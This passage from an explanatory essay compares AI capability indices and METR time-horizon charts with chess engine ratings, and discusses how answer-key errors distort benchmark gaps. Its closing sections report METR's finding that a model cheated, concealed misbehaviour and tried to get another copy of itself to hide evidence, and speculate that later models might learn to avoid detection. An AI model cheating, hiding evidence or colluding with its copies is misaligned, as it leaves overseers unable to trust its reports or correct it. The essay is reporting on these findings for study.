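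Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from such data that METR's chart badly overstates what agents can do, and that the gap is growing. His claim about the level is well supported, and METR says that its tasks are cleaner than real work. The evidence on growth is less clear. If k is 1, which fits OpenAI's March figures, the rise from March to October implies that the horizon on OpenAI's research tasks doubled roughly every four or five months, close to METR's trend. Naam looks at 80% success from June to October and finds much slower growth than the forecasts projected. OpenAI's staff may also have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), which could make growth look faster or slower than it was.

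### An index with no human on it

The Epoch Capabilities Index works without human times. Epoch AI starts from the scores of many models on many benchmarks and assumes that each score follows a curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − d)))

C is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A joint fit estimates all these numbers. No model has to take every benchmark, because models that took both an old and a new one connect the two, as common opponents connect engines. A benchmark on which every recent model scores close to 100% gives almost no information about the differences between them.

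Elo ratings need a convention only for the zero point, but this curve also needs one for the size of a point, because doubling every C and d and halving every a gives the same predictions. Epoch therefore fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which sets the scale for the other values.

Companies have begun to calculate their own versions. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI* reports that OpenAI's shows progress of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 a year since late 2024 in Epoch's estimate. The periods, models and benchmarks can all differ, so the 2.4-point difference may not mean that progress has sped up. METR found that scores on Anthropic's version have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A ratio of two growth rates is easier to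 interpret than a number of points because it doesn't depend on the scale's zero point or unit size. But METR's investigation covered unreleased Anthropic models, and outsiders can't repeat those measurements the way any reader can rerun CCRL's published games.

The ratio depends on whether a point means the same amount across the whole scale. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has this property, the way one degree Celsius is always the same amount of heat. If he is right, benchmarks can show that one model is better than another, but "twice as fast" has no firm meaning. CCRL's lists show the same problem on a small scale. Its testers changed one setting in 2024, and the gaps between engines widened although no engine played better.

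The objection has a partial answer for engines, because a rating gap at least predicts the score between two players. A gap on Epoch's index predicts benchmark scores, which matter only as much as the benchmarks do. The voting rules that Lanctot and colleagues apply to games also work with benchmarks as the voters, each ranking the models. A test scored in seconds and one scored in percentages then need no common unit, and the evaluator decides openly how much each should count. But the result is only a ranking, so it can't show how fast models are improving.

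### When the answer key is wrong

Chess results don't depend on an answer key, but most benchmark scores do. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics problems, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems. A perfect solver would have scored 58% on the original version if every error had caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, though not every error does.

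Errors in an answer key barely change the measured gap between weak models, but they shrink the gap between strong ones considerably. Suppose one answer in ten in the key is wrong and no model ever gives the same wrong answer. Two models that solve 25% and 40% of the problems then score 22.5% and 36%, and the Elo gap between them shrinks from 120 points to 115. Two models that solve 90% and 95% score 81% and 85.5%, and their gap shrinks from 130 points to 56. Unnoticed errors therefore make progress appear to slow as models approach the top, much as Bayeselo's old draw setting compressed the gaps between the best engines.

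The people who write the answer key can also be weaker than the models they are testing. Regan had the same difficulty when he used Rybka to judge moves. Once models solve problems that few mathematicians can, a model that disagrees with the key may be right, so someone has to check each case. This is still possible in mathematics, because a proof can be much easier to check than to find, but many of the questions people ask chatbots have no such check.

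### Strength and conduct

Engine rating lists can measure relative strength without human players, and this partly carries over to language models. Game Arena can rank models at chess however strong they become, and Epoch can extend its index as long as someone writes harder benchmarks with correct answer keys. Some researchers also treat oversight as a contest between an overseer and a stronger system, and use the gap between their ratings to predict how often the overseer will catch the system misbehaving.

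None of these scales measures how a system behaves when nobody is scoring it. This hardly matters for an engine, which only returns moves. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol describes a model that cheats and conceals misbehaviour, and OpenAI told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. Such a model could still come first in any of the four rankings, and cheating would raise its position in a test that counts cheating as success.

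METR focused on what the model could do, because it considers capability the main limit on catastrophic risk for now. It was somewhat reassured that the bad behaviour was easy to see, since this suggests that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch something worse. If later models misbehave much less, METR would be more worried in one respect, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. It says that a test before release can't settle this, and that evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.
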